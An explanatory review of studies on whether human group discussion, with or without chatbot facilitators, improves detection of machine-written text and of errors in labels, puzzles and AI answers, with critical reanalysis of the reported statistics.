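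Five other freelancers, who often used language models for writing, did far better. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. The researchers had selected these five for their high scores on the first 60 articles, so they were not typical users.

These reviewers' reasons had little to do with logic. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar in 25%. Originality, unnatural quotations and clarity were also common. Spotting words a machine uses often is a good way to identify its writing, but it doesn't help find errors. Each article also had a single author, human or machine, so there were no transitions between human and machine paragraphs where contradictions might arise.

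Russell and colleagues' five experts judged the articles without discussing them. Each relied on somewhat different clues, and a majority vote kept one expert's mistakes from deciding the result. One expert took informal language as a sign of a human author, and recognised as machine-written only 5 of the 30 articles that o1-pro wrote from an ordinary prompt. When the researchers told o1-pro how to avoid sounding like a machine, that expert recognised none of its 30 articles, but the majority identified all of them.

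## Live group discussion with and without a chatbot that asks questions

In the 2023 study, only the writing experts talked to each other. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with freelancers who talked by text chat, and gave half the groups a chatbot that asked them questions. Participants again had to choose the one machine-written paragraph out of three, so they could answer correctly without finding an error.

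### Fourteen articles, judged twice

Lee and colleagues recruited 49 freelancers on Upwork. They advertised for fluent English speakers and did not ask for a background in writing, so the freelancers were probably closer to lay reviewers than the 2023 experts were.

Seven of the 14 articles came from the earlier study and contained a GPT-2 paragraph. They were fairly easy, because the researchers drew them from articles that three language models had all judged correctly. For each of the other seven, GPT-3.5 wrote a new paragraph. It had the text on both sides of the gap, so unlike GPT-2, it could avoid contradicting what came next. The researchers then discarded GPT-3.5 paragraphs that were inconsistent or incoherent. This made the task harder, but it also removed many of the contradictions that a careful reader might have caught.

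Each participant first judged all 14 articles alone. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups of two or three to discuss the same articles. Members who disagreed could still submit different answers. Ten groups (25 people) had the chatbot and ten (24 people) did not, which makes 11 pairs and nine groups of three in total.

### How the bot chooses and words a question

The bot, DeepFakeDeLiBot, stores excerpts from earlier group chats, each paired with a question that someone asked next. During a discussion, it converts the last five messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It compares this embedding with that of each stored excerpt using cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction.

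The bot then takes the questions that followed the five most similar excerpts, and a classifier predicts which would help the group most. A small language model rewrites that question with the right names and paragraph numbers. For example, a stored question about why somebody ruled out a card might become one about why somebody ruled out paragraph 3.

The cards come from *DeliData* (2021), a collection of 500 group chats about a logic puzzle. Many of its questions were too specific to the puzzle, so Lee and colleagues added others from ten pilot sessions and five transcribed discussions of machine-written text.

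The bot chooses its question based on the chat, not the article, so it can ask why someone suspects paragraph 2, for example, but can't detect that paragraph 2 contradicts paragraph 1.

### Thirty more right answers, with or without the bot

| Groups | Right alone | Right after discussion | Additional right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bot | 45.83% | 54.76% | 30 of 336 |
| With the bot | 48.86% | 57.43% | 30 of 350 |

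The last column is calculated from the percentages. Each person judged 14 articles, so 24 people gave 336 answers and 25 people gave 350. People with the bot started about 3 points ahead and finished 2.67 points ahead. The final difference is not significant (p = 0.482). Both kinds of group gained exactly 30 right answers, although Lee and colleagues describe the groups with the bot as having improved slightly more.

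The study was too small to show that the bot makes no difference. If every answer is treated as independent, final accuracy with the bot could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points lower to 10 points higher than without it. The true uncertainty is larger, because people who have just talked to each other don't give independent answers.

The improvement from working alone to working in a group is much clearer (p = 0.0004 without the bot and p = 0.0013 with it), though these tests also appear to treat members of the same group as independent. Voting could account for only about 3 of the nearly 9 points gained, averaged over everyone in the study. Two people who disagree and pick one of their answers at random are right no more often than either is alone. Groups of three could gain about 5 points by voting if their mistakes were independent.

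Rereading is a more serious alternative explanation, as it was in the 2023 study. Everyone saw the same articles twice, and nobody reread them alone for comparison. Participants may also have improved with practice. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over a person's first 15 to 20 judgments of news texts and fell after about 30. This is only weak evidence because about 98% of their texts were machine-written, so participants could have improved just by becoming more suspicious. But Lee and colleagues' participants began their group session after 14 judgments, when practice might still have been helping.

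In the exit survey, participants said the group had given them a "second pair of eyes" and helped them notice things they would have missed alone. They may be right, but they could not know what they would have noticed on a second reading by themselves.

### What changed in the talk

| Average per article | Without the bot | With the bot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per person | 4.92 | 6.15 | 0.006 |
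| Share of groups that agreed on an answer | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Share of messages probing reasons | 1.68% | 3.48% | 0.001 |
| Paragraphs discussed as possible answers | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Types of reason submitted | 2.76 | 2.75 | 0.92 |

These counts exclude the bot's own messages. Some of the increases are still nearly automatic, because anyone who replies to a question about paragraph 3 has sent another message and may have mentioned another paragraph.

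The increase in probing is more interesting because it suggests that people started asking each other for reasons. Probing was still rare, at about one message in 29, and the researchers' examples of it seem to be swapped. Their example of probing for reasons is "Are we going for paragraph 2?", while their example of probing for a solution asks why someone had ruled out paragraph 3. The mistake is probably only in the text, but if the researchers also swapped the labels in the analysis, people with the bot were asking about each other's choices more often, not their reasons.

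In either case, the extra talk did not lead groups to submit more types of reasons. Lee and colleagues don't report how often groups cited logical errors or contradictions, so their results can't confirm the 2023 finding that teams that cited a contradiction were usually right.

Two of the published chat excerpts show how much the bot's question matters. In one, a participant felt that paragraph 2 was "kind of off" but couldn't explain why. The bot asked what made it stand out. A second participant said it read like a story, and the first then noticed that the paragraph was about Ebola while the others were about Covid.

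In the other excerpt, one participant chose paragraph 1 because of "some logical gaps" and another chose it for its grammar. The bot asked whether everyone agreed on paragraph 1, and they did. Lee and colleagues give this as an example of a relevant question because it matched the topic of the conversation. But it was a poor question for finding errors, since it didn't require anyone to say what the logical gaps were, and the group couldn't check whether they were real.

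Groups ignored more than 40% of the bot's messages, by an automatic estimate. Sometimes the bot asked about a paragraph after the group had settled on a different one, and some groups moved so fast that it had little chance to ask anything. Six of the ten groups with the bot did better than their members had done alone, and the other four did the same or worse. The bot wrote 8% of the messages in the groups that improved and 5% in the rest. Slower groups give the bot more chances to speak, so this difference doesn't show that it helped.

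### Agreement, variety of reasons and being right

Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate how eight features of a discussion related to a group's performance. Holding the other features constant, the share of members with the right answer was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the group agreed. It was about 6 points higher for each additional type of reason and about 10 points higher for each additional paragraph discussed.

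The researchers call the outcome in this regression a performance gain, but it was the share of members who were right after the discussion, regardless of how many were right before. Some articles are easier than others. If a paragraph about Ebola appears in an article about Covid, people will probably find several things wrong with it, agree about it and be right, and most of them would have been right alone. The regression therefore doesn't show that groups should aim for agreement or list more reasons.

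People who agree are also more likely to be right when they haven't talked. Suppose two people judge an article independently. Each picks the right paragraph half the time and otherwise picks at random between the two wrong ones. They both choose the right paragraph 25% of the time and the same wrong one 12.5% of the time, so when they agree, they are right two-thirds of the time. When they disagree, 40% of their answers are right. This 27-point gap is larger than the one in the regression.

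When a second regression used the actual change from solo to group performance, the relationships disappeared. Agreement and each additional type of reason were each associated with a gain of only 0.6 points, and neither result was close to significant.

The comparison between groups with and without the bot is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the bot at random. The bot seems to have increased agreement by 10 percentage points without making people more accurate. But even if reaching agreement really did raise accuracy by 20 points, a 10-point increase in agreement would raise overall accuracy by only about 2 points, which is too little for this study to have detected.

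### Bringing out what only one member knows

Discussion should be most useful when one person has noticed something the others missed. Psychologists study a similar problem with the hidden profile task, in which each group member has different facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave such a task to 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not.

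| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore began with a different favourite, and only the first member's was right.

Two-thirds of the groups had help from GPT-5. After each new message, GPT-5 scored out of 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote a message that did so. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately.

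GPT-5's instructions did not include the ratings or the right candidate. In the shared version, though, they listed which kinds of rating each member held, so the bot could prompt the right person about teaching or funding. A bot that helps people review an AI answer would have no such list, because nobody knows in advance who will spot the contradiction.

| Facilitation | Private ratings of the right candidate revealed (of 6) | Groups that voted unanimously (of 46) | Unanimous and right |
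|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 23 | 15 |
| Private messages | 1.9 | 37 | 26 |
| Messages to the group | 2.3 | 38 | 26 |

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Without facilitation, 32.6% of groups were correct, compared with 56.5% under either kind of facilitation. Messages to the whole group led members to share slightly more information that only one of them had (p = 0.014 on a one-sided test). Private messages had no clear effect on sharing, yet those groups were correct just as often, so increased sharing can't be the main reason accuracy rose.

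According to the unanimity column, which follows from the odds ratios in the paper, facilitation brought far more groups to agreement. Unanimous groups were right at similar rates with or without it (between 65% and 70%), and the number that agreed on a wrong candidate rose from 8 to 11 or 12. Facilitation still improved the results, because most of the additional agreement was on the right candidate. But some of the groups that split without facilitation may already have had two votes for the right candidate, and a majority rule would have counted those as successes.

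The scoring may also help explain why Lee and colleagues' bot looked less useful. The bot increased agreement too, but Lee and colleagues scored each person's answer separately, so a group got no extra credit for being unanimous.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that sharing more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Their 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event, and every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. Groups in which GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator. But 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the right city, compared with 31% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

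These groups failed to use much of what they had heard. If they had added up the good and bad points raised in their own discussions, about 60% of them would have chosen the right city, with or without GPT-4o.

Córdova and colleagues used a newer model and smaller groups than Alsobay and colleagues, and their task also had a member who favoured the right candidate from the start. A review team may or may not have such a member. One reviewer may already have rejected the answer because she spotted a contradiction, in which case she needs to speak up and be believed. Or all the reviewers may have accepted it, with one vaguely aware that two dates didn't match. She might mention the dates and the team might still approve the answer, much as Alsobay and colleagues' groups shared their facts and still chose wrongly.

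Unlike people in a hidden profile task, reviewers all have the same text in front of them, so they can check a contradiction that someone points out.

### Five votes without discussion

A group can also do very well without talking if its members are good at the task and notice different things. One example is Russell and colleagues' panel of five frequent users of language models, who judged whether whole articles were machine-written.

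| Reviewer | Machine-written articles caught (of 150) | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Second | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Third | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Fourth | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Fifth | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

The fourth reviewer, who caught the most machine-written articles, missed four and raised nine false alarms. The vote missed one and raised no false alarms, which is about what the reviewers' individual scores would predict if their mistakes were independent (1.2 misses and almost no false alarms).

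The reviewers' mistakes were nearly independent, probably because they looked for different clues. One noticed that invented experts tended to be called Emily or Sarah. At least one of these names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but none of the other reviewers noticed the pattern. Another paid attention to whether quotations sounded natural. The vote was wrong only about an article by o1-pro on the search for a ninth planet. The three reviewers who got it wrong all relied mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure and hadn't found enough to object to.

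Discussion might have helped with that article, because the reviewer who knew about Emily and Sarah could have told the others. But reviewers who teach each other their clues also start to judge articles in more similar ways, so they are more likely to be fooled by the same article.

Heavy use of chatbots doesn't guarantee this kind of skill. After finding their first strong reviewer, Russell and colleagues tried ten more freelancers who often used language models and had written or edited professionally. Five failed a trial of five difficult articles, and another scored below 90% on the full set of 60.

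Russell and colleagues sorted the panel's reasons into 14 named categories, none of which was for logical errors or self-contradiction. The closest category, factual accuracy, came up in 7.2% of explanations, far less often than vocabulary and sentence structure. One reviewer objected to an article that gave "quad axel" as another name for a backflip, but reviewers rarely identified machine-written articles by such mistakes.

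A panel of people is no longer necessary for identifying machine-written text. The best version of GPT-4o that Russell and colleagues tested caught 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a simple prompt on a much larger collection of texts. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, about as good as the best specialised detector.

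Desai and colleagues also found that models did better when they had to list their observations before giving a verdict. Listing observations first raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy about the source of a text's ideas by more than 10 points when a machine had written the text from a person's ideas. If people benefit in the same way, a bot like Lee and colleagues' might help more if it asked for reasons before anyone named a paragraph.

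## Discussion of disputed labels and of a logic puzzle

Groups looking for a machine-written paragraph did better after they talked, but rereading could explain some of the gain. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) compared discussion with rereading in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They had crowd workers argue in writing over texts the workers had labelled differently, and kept the messages. *DeliData* contains similar chats between people working on a logic puzzle. Neither task involved reviewing an AI system's answer, but both records show in some detail how talking changes what people think.

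### Arguing over a disputed label

Schaekermann and colleagues used two tasks. In the more objective one, workers decided whether a sentence expressed a certain relation between a person and a place. In one sentence, Litvinenko died of poisoning "in his home in London", and workers used a written definition of "lived in" to decide whether the sentence expressed that he lived there. In the subjective task, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without a definition. Each task had 40 texts, and five earlier labellers had split three to two on every review.

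The 316 workers went through four stages, starting an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported each label.
2. Software put the workers into groups of three, with exactly one dissenter on each disputed text. Everyone wrote at least one message explaining their label.
3. They read the messages, wrote at least one more, and privately chose a final label. They could also choose "irresolvable".
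4. They saw each other's final choices and said why they had or hadn't agreed.

Some workers dropped out along the way, which left 206 groups of three and 102 pairs who disagreed.

The final choice was private, so a worker who had agreed in the chat just to end the argument could still keep her original label. But the researchers promised $0.50 for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer, so a lone dissenter could earn the money only by persuading both of the others or giving in.

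### Which disputes ended in agreement

A dispute counted as resolved if everyone still in the group chose the same one of the two labels. Schaekermann and colleagues don't give the overall share, but one of their tests, on 136 groups of three, provides a lower limit. The test result is possible only if the original majority won in either 63 or 73 of those groups. In the others, either the dissenter persuaded both of the other members or the group stayed split, so at least 46% of the groups reached agreement.

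The majority won about half the time, which the researchers take as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. That doesn't follow, because the other half combines disputes the dissenter won with disputes that were never resolved. If nearly all the groups in that half stayed split, the majority won almost every dispute that was resolved.

The reasons for a dispute seem to matter a good deal to whether workers end up agreeing. After the discussion, workers chose from a list of possible reasons, and the researchers estimated how each reason related to the odds of agreement (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing).

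| Reason workers gave for the dispute | Odds of agreement if everyone gave this reason, relative to nobody giving it |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on personal taste | 0.12 |
| The text has features pointing both ways | 0.23 |
| People define the category differently | 0.23 |
| Missing context, an easily missed detail, or a need for expertise | No clear effect |

If a group's chance of agreeing were otherwise 70% (an invented figure), a ratio of 0.12 would reduce it to about 21%. Workers' comments fit this pattern. One wrote about the relation task, "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn", while others said that sarcasm depends on how people view it. But workers gave these reasons after arguing, and people who failed to agree may well decide that the question was a matter of taste.

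There was no clear difference between the two tasks once the model included these reasons. Groups of three had about half the odds of agreement that pairs had, which is not very surprising, since three people had to agree on a label instead of two.

Agreement was also more likely to be correct when workers blamed missing context, and less likely when they thought the text needed an expert. The instructions for the relation task told workers not to fill gaps with their own assumptions, so one worker could correct another by pointing to that rule. Workers have no similar way to correct each other when nobody in the group has the necessary knowledge.

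### Talking compared with looking again

To separate the effect of discussion from that of rereading, Schaekermann and colleagues randomly assigned other workers to reconsider their labels without talking. Of these, 24 only reread the texts, and 26 also saw who had agreed or disagreed with them. On the relation sentences with known answers, labels from workers who had talked had significantly higher F1 scores than labels from either of these groups, and higher scores than workers' original labels. Neither rereading nor seeing who had agreed or disagreed made a detectable difference.

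This evidence supports discussion more strongly than the studies of machine-written paragraphs do. The comparison groups were small, though, so a modest benefit from rereading might not have shown up. The scores also excluded any label that a worker changed to "irresolvable", so someone who gave up on a wrong label no longer counted as wrong.

The size of the gain is less clear because the researchers plotted the scores without stating the averages. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, later calculated accuracy from the same data and found that it rose only from 47.16% to 48.86%. But their calculation included labels that nobody had disputed or discussed. The number of groups suggests that workers discussed roughly a quarter of all the labels. If the whole improvement came from the discussed labels, accuracy on them rose by about 7 percentage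 points.

### A chatbot that asks for reasons

Khadar and colleagues wanted the benefits of discussion without bringing several workers online at once. They replaced the other workers with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and told it to question people's reasoning without using outside knowledge. Each of the 133 participants labelled one review and one relation sentence, discussed both with the model, and could then change their labels.

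In one exchange, a participant had labeled a review straightforward. The bot asked whether any part of it could be sarcastic, and the participant found a sarcastic passage and changed the label. The bot had prompted the participant to look for evidence against the original label but had offered no argument of its own.

| Relation labels with a known answer | Right before | Right after | Number of labels |
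|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who talked to the bot | 53.52% | 64.79% | 71 |
| Workers in the 2018 study | 47.16% | 48.86% | 1,003 |

The bot looks much better than human partners in the table only because everyone in the 2025 study discussed their label. The 11-point gain is eight more right answers out of 71, so the true gain could easily be no larger than the 7 points estimated for the discussed labels in 2018.

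The gain came entirely from sentences that did not express the relation, which participants judged correctly 29 times out of 45, up from 20 before the discussion. For sentences that did express it, they were right 17 times out of 26, down from 18. Someone who always chose "not expressed" would have scored 63%, almost as well as participants did after the discussion. The bot sometimes wrongly told people that the relation had to be explicit, and this mistake could have raised their scores because "not expressed" was the correct answer in most cases.

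Across both tasks, the share of labels participants were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85%, although about a third of their final relation labels with a known answer were wrong. The bot's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one person said that you could "steam roll the AI". A reviewer who defends a mistaken flag to such a bot may become more confident in it.

On the sarcasm task, 6% of participants changed their label, compared with 11% of the 2018 labels, a difference that could be chance.

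### Four cards and a rule

The *DeliData* groups worked on the card selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. In one group, the cards showed A, S, 6 and 7. Participants had to choose only the cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

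| Card | What could be on the other side | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number would break the rule | Yes |
| S | Nothing could break the rule, which doesn't mention consonants | No |
| 6 | A vowel would fit the rule, and a consonant would be irrelevant | No |
| 7 | A vowel would break the rule | Yes |

The right answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 6. Turning over the 6 would be useful only if the rule also said that every even number has a vowel behind it. The invented library answer contains the same mistake, where the fact that all branches lend laptops seems to show that anywhere lending laptops is a branch.

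*DeliData* attributes the usual answer to confirmation bias, since people look for a card that could support the rule instead of one that could break it. They may also just be choosing the two kinds of card the rule mentions.

Participants first answered the puzzle alone, then discussed it by text chat, usually for a few minutes. Afterward, each submitted a final answer and earned an extra dollar if it was right. The instructions warned that most people get the task wrong.

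### How one group found the answer

In the group given the cards A, S, 6 and 7, nobody began with the right answer. The three members used the names Leopard, Alpaca and Tiger. Leopard chose 6 and S. Alpaca chose A because they thought only one card was allowed. Tiger chose A, 6 and 7.

Alpaca asked for an explanation. Tiger replied that turning over the 7 would show whether it had a consonant behind it, then corrected "consonant" to "vowel", which was the right reason for choosing the 7.

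Tiger then asked why anyone needed the S. Leopard answered that it might have an even number behind it, and that the 6 might have a vowel. Because Leopard had given a reason, Alpaca could point out that the rule said vowels have even numbers, not that even numbers have vowels. Leopard replied, "Actually yeah I change my answer to A and 7". Tiger then dropped the 6 as well, Alpaca added the 7, and all three agreed on A and 7.

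Tiger had started with one card too many and Alpaca with one too few. Tiger argued for turning over the 7, and Alpaca argued against turning over the 6. If the group had instead voted and turned over every card that at least two members had chosen, it would have picked A and 6, the usual wrong answer.

### How often groups improved

The share of participants with the right answer rose from 11% before discussion to 33% afterwards. The members' average score went up in 64% of the 500 groups. Each person earned a quarter of a point for each card they correctly turned over or left alone, so a group could improve without anyone solving the puzzle. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 of the groups, counting only fully correct answers, and found that 41% had improved and 4% had got worse.

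In 43.8% of the groups where at least one member finished with the right answer, no member had started with it. So discussion helped groups find right answers as well as spread them among members.

Discussion spread right answers less effectively than one might expect, given how short the explanation is. When exactly one member started with the right answer, that person persuaded at least one other in only 35% of groups. In 4% of all chats, the group talked a correct member out of the right answer. Most groups had no correct member to begin with, so judging by how many people started out right, this happened in at least about one in ten of the groups that had one.

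Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, found that groups gained more when their members started with a wider range of answers (p = 0.001). Having a member who was already right made no clear difference (p = 0.079). But this comparison understates how useful such a member is, because she can't improve on her own answer, and that holds down the group's average gain even if she persuades someone else.

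*DeliData* also found that groups tended to discuss more possible solutions when members asked each other for reasons (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation was weaker for questions about particular solutions (0.26). These links may not be causal, since longer chats have more room for both questions and solutions. A bot built on *DeliData* to ask such questions did not measurably improve accuracy.

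### Which message changes someone's mind

Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022), in *What makes you change your mind?*, tried to predict which messages in these chats would lead someone to change their answer. They scored their models from 0 to 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Predicting a change after every message scored 0.07. A model that used only how far the chat had progressed scored 0.17, and the best model, which also used the words and the group's changing answers, scored 0.25. Argument words such as "need" and "odd" helped, but the predictions were still poor.

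Part of the difficulty is deciding what caused the change. The researchers credited the last message another person sent before it. Under this rule, "yeah makes sense" counts as a cause in one published chat. In Leopard's case, the credit would go to Alpaca's objection to the 6, which explains why Leopard dropped that card but not why Leopard added the 7. Tiger had given the reason to add it several messages earlier.

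### Agreement among people and among simulated people

Shao examined how often everyone in a group ended up with the same answer. This happened in 24% of the 100 groups if the last recorded choices of the fifth of participants who never posted a message are included, and in 57% if they are excluded. By the first measure, 11% of groups agreed on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones, so agreement was a poor sign that a group had solved the puzzle.

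Shao then replayed the same groups with language models. Each simulated member started with one real participant's answer and was told to defend it. Of the 45 human groups where everyone had posted, 51% reached full agreement. The simulated versions of those groups agreed 85% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode.

Groups simulated with the reasoning mode usually agreed on the right cards, perhaps because the puzzle was in the training data. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of such groups agreed on a wrong answer. Simulated reviewers could therefore be very misleading about how often a human team would agree, or how far to trust an answer the team agreed on.

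Shao also ran the original puzzle with the simulated members unable to read each other's messages. In chat mode, 26% of these groups agreed on the right answer and 5% on a wrong one. Letting members read the messages raised these figures to 55% and 32%.

### Checking arguments or following the group

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have an explanation for why human groups can do better than their members. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, summarise it as the view that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. Someone defending an answer looks for points in its favour and tends to neglect the problems, while listeners who disagree have more reason to look for them. If everyone wants the right answer, the group can divide the work, with each person making one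 case and checking the others'.

The rival explanation is that people conform to the majority whatever the arguments. If so, discussion would mostly spread the answer that was already popular, which in the card puzzle is usually A and 6.

Conformity doesn't easily explain how groups reach an answer that none of their members started with. It also doesn't fit the 2018 result very well, since workers became more accurate after exchanging reasons but not after only seeing who disagreed with them. The argumentative account would predict Leopard's change of mind. Leopard saw nothing wrong with choosing the 6 until Alpaca, who hadn't chosen it, explained the problem.

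But listeners don't always check an argument carefully. In another *DeliData* chat, a participant called Narwhal argued that the group needed only the A, because the other cards were odd numbers or consonants. They should also have turned over any odd number. A second member, Bee, replied "makes sense" and later "sounds good to me". The third, Beaver, wrote "ok", and all three settled on A alone. Bee had started with A and the card next to it. The published chat doesn't show what that card was, but if it was the odd number, Bee gave up the right answer.

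Some correct members persuaded nobody or changed to a wrong answer, which also counts against a strong version of the argumentative account. Agreement on a wrong answer is by itself weaker evidence for conformity, since people who all make the usual mistake will agree without influencing each other. The chats can't show whether someone who wrote "makes sense" was convinced or just giving in. The same question arises when a minority judge gives way to a panel.

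None of these studies directly tested whether people check others' arguments better than their own, which would require showing people the same argument both as theirs and as someone else's. Some of the benefit may come simply from having to explain. Tiger corrected a mistake before anyone objected to it, and Khadar and colleagues' participants reconsidered their labels when a bot with no opinion asked them questions. A reviewer might not need an opponent to notice a gap in her own reasoning, even if, as De Jong and colleagues argue, language models make poor opponents because they have no stake in the outcome.

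The argumentative account explains the improvements better, at least when someone states a reason that others can check. When nobody does, group members have little to judge by except who believes what, and conformity seems more likely.

### What carries over to reviewing AI answers

Reports of self-contradiction resemble the card puzzle and the "lived in" sentences, because a short argument can usually settle whether the report is right. Disputes over whether an answer is misleading, or whether an omission matters, are more like the sarcasm task. A written definition might help with those disputes, as it seems to have helped with the relation sentences.

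Finding the error in the first place is a different problem. People solving the card puzzle know they must choose among four cards, whereas an AI answer may contain dozens of statements with nothing to show which two conflict. Schaekermann and colleagues' workers discussed only their disagreements, so, as with reconciliation, shared mistakes never came up. The *DeliData* participants also knew that most people fail the puzzle, which may have made them more willing to change their minds than reviewers would be with an answer that looks fine.

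The puzzle bears more directly on logical errors, because people who get it wrong usually read a rule backwards. Only 11% of people solved it alone, so some reviewers will probably accept an AI answer that makes the same mistake. The figure doesn't show how many, because choosing cards is harder than judging a conclusion that is already written. Someone who would turn over the 6 might still see that a café with laptops isn't a branch of the library.

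Review teams may not question each other as much as the puzzle groups did. The *DeliData* researchers sorted 110 messages from Uchendu and colleagues' discussions of machine-written text using the same categories as for the puzzle chats. Only one message (about 1%) asked for a reason and 33 (30%) expressed agreement, compared with about 3% and 15% in the puzzle chats. The sample is too small to say how typical this was, but a published excerpt shows the risk that a vague reason will go unquestioned. One member suggested "Contradicts previous sentences" as a reason, and the next reply was "I agree with that statement." Nobody says which sentences in the excerpt, which the researchers shortened.

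## Second reviewers and the errors the first ones missed

Reviewers can't discuss an error they have all missed until something draws their attention to it, which a language model can sometimes do. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used models to find doubtful labels in existing text datasets, then had two experts re-examine them.

### Labels that models disputed

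Each item paired a source text with a shorter text to check against it, such as a news article and a machine-written summary. The shorter text was already labeled "consistent" if the source supported everything in it and "inconsistent" if not. Errors were conflicts with the source or claims it didn't support, not self-contradictions. In one example, a 15-year-old had driven a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends. The summary said he was "driving a taxi on a night taxi", but it was already labeled "consistent".

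The researchers took 160 items from each of four collections. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged every item using four differently worded prompts, and their combined answer differed from the existing label on 182 of the 640 items. Two of the researchers then labelled 222 items, including those 182, without seeing the existing labels or the models' answers. They concluded that 84 of the existing labels were wrong, or 13% of the 640.

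When the models disagreed with a label, they were right a little less than half the time, but over two-thirds of the time when they were more than 95% confident. The true share of wrong labels is probably above 13%, because the researchers kept every label the models agreed with, and some of those could also be wrong.

About 58% of the corrections changed "inconsistent" to "consistent". One labeller had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent, although the source described Hillary Clinton as that year's Democratic nominee. But the collections contained more "inconsistent" labels to begin with, and the error rates were similar. Roughly 12% of "inconsistent" labels and 15% of "consistent" ones were wrong.

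### How two experts settled their disagreements

The two experts knew the guidelines well, but their separate labels matched on only 76% of the 222 items. Discussing the items they disagreed on raised agreement to 93% and Fleiss's kappa, another agreement statistic, from 0.49 to 0.85. Judging by the percentages, they had disagreed on about 54 items and settled about 39 of them.

Of the labels reviewers changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues think this suggests that contradictions are hard to find and that some reviewers miss them at first. That is plausible, since a conflict is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

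However, it is easier to argue that a text is inconsistent, because the person claiming it can point to a particular phrase while her colleague has to defend the whole text. Two people could therefore agree on "inconsistent" even when the objection is weak. The other three in ten changes went the opposite way, so the experts also talked each other out of some flags.

### Crowd workers on the same task

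Nahum and colleagues also gave 400 of the items to crowd workers, with three workers on each. The researchers rejected nearly half of all submissions, often because the worker had copied the explanation from the text, but even the labels they kept were close to random, with a kappa of 0.07. By majority vote, the workers labeled 76% of the items consistent, compared with about 37% in the existing labels. Of the items that all three workers labeled consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the existing and the corrected labels.

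The models scored an F1 of 0.83 against the corrected labels. This comparison slightly favours the models, because the corrected labels count them as right whenever they agreed with the existing labels. But the gap is large, and models have improved much since. The workers had passed only the usual checks on their Amazon Mechanical Turk record, so the result applies to untrained crowd workers, not to all non-experts. Workers who labelled more items were more accurate, perhaps because they learned or because careless workers left early.

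### Medical answers with scattered errors

An error in one phrase of a long, mostly correct answer is harder to find. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied such errors in 541 chatbot answers to questions a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or childhood infections. They had instructed the chatbot to insert an error in 140 of the answers.

The first reviewers were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers. The AI researchers were the closest to lay reviewers, but they and the students had to find at least one source for each answer. Everyone rated each answer as a whole, then flagged, passage by passage, false statements and misleading claims about certainty, risk or urgency.

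At least two people reviewed each of 1,741 passages that made a claim. They all accepted 1,333, all flagged 6 and disagreed on 402. GPT-5 then flagged 389 passages that no first reviewer had flagged. If Cecil and Freedman had relied only on the first reviewers' labels, 2% of GPT-5's flags on the passages where the first reviewers agreed would have counted as correct.

The researchers sent 834 suspect passages to two kinds of adjudicator, who decided whether the suspected errors were real. General practitioners (GPs) judged from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers looked for published evidence.

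First reviewers' flags were right 87% of the time by the GPs' verdicts and 75% of the time by the fact-checkers'. The reviewers caught 21% of the errors by the GPs' verdicts and 20% by the fact-checkers'. With catch rates this low, a majority vote would discard most of the errors that anyone found.

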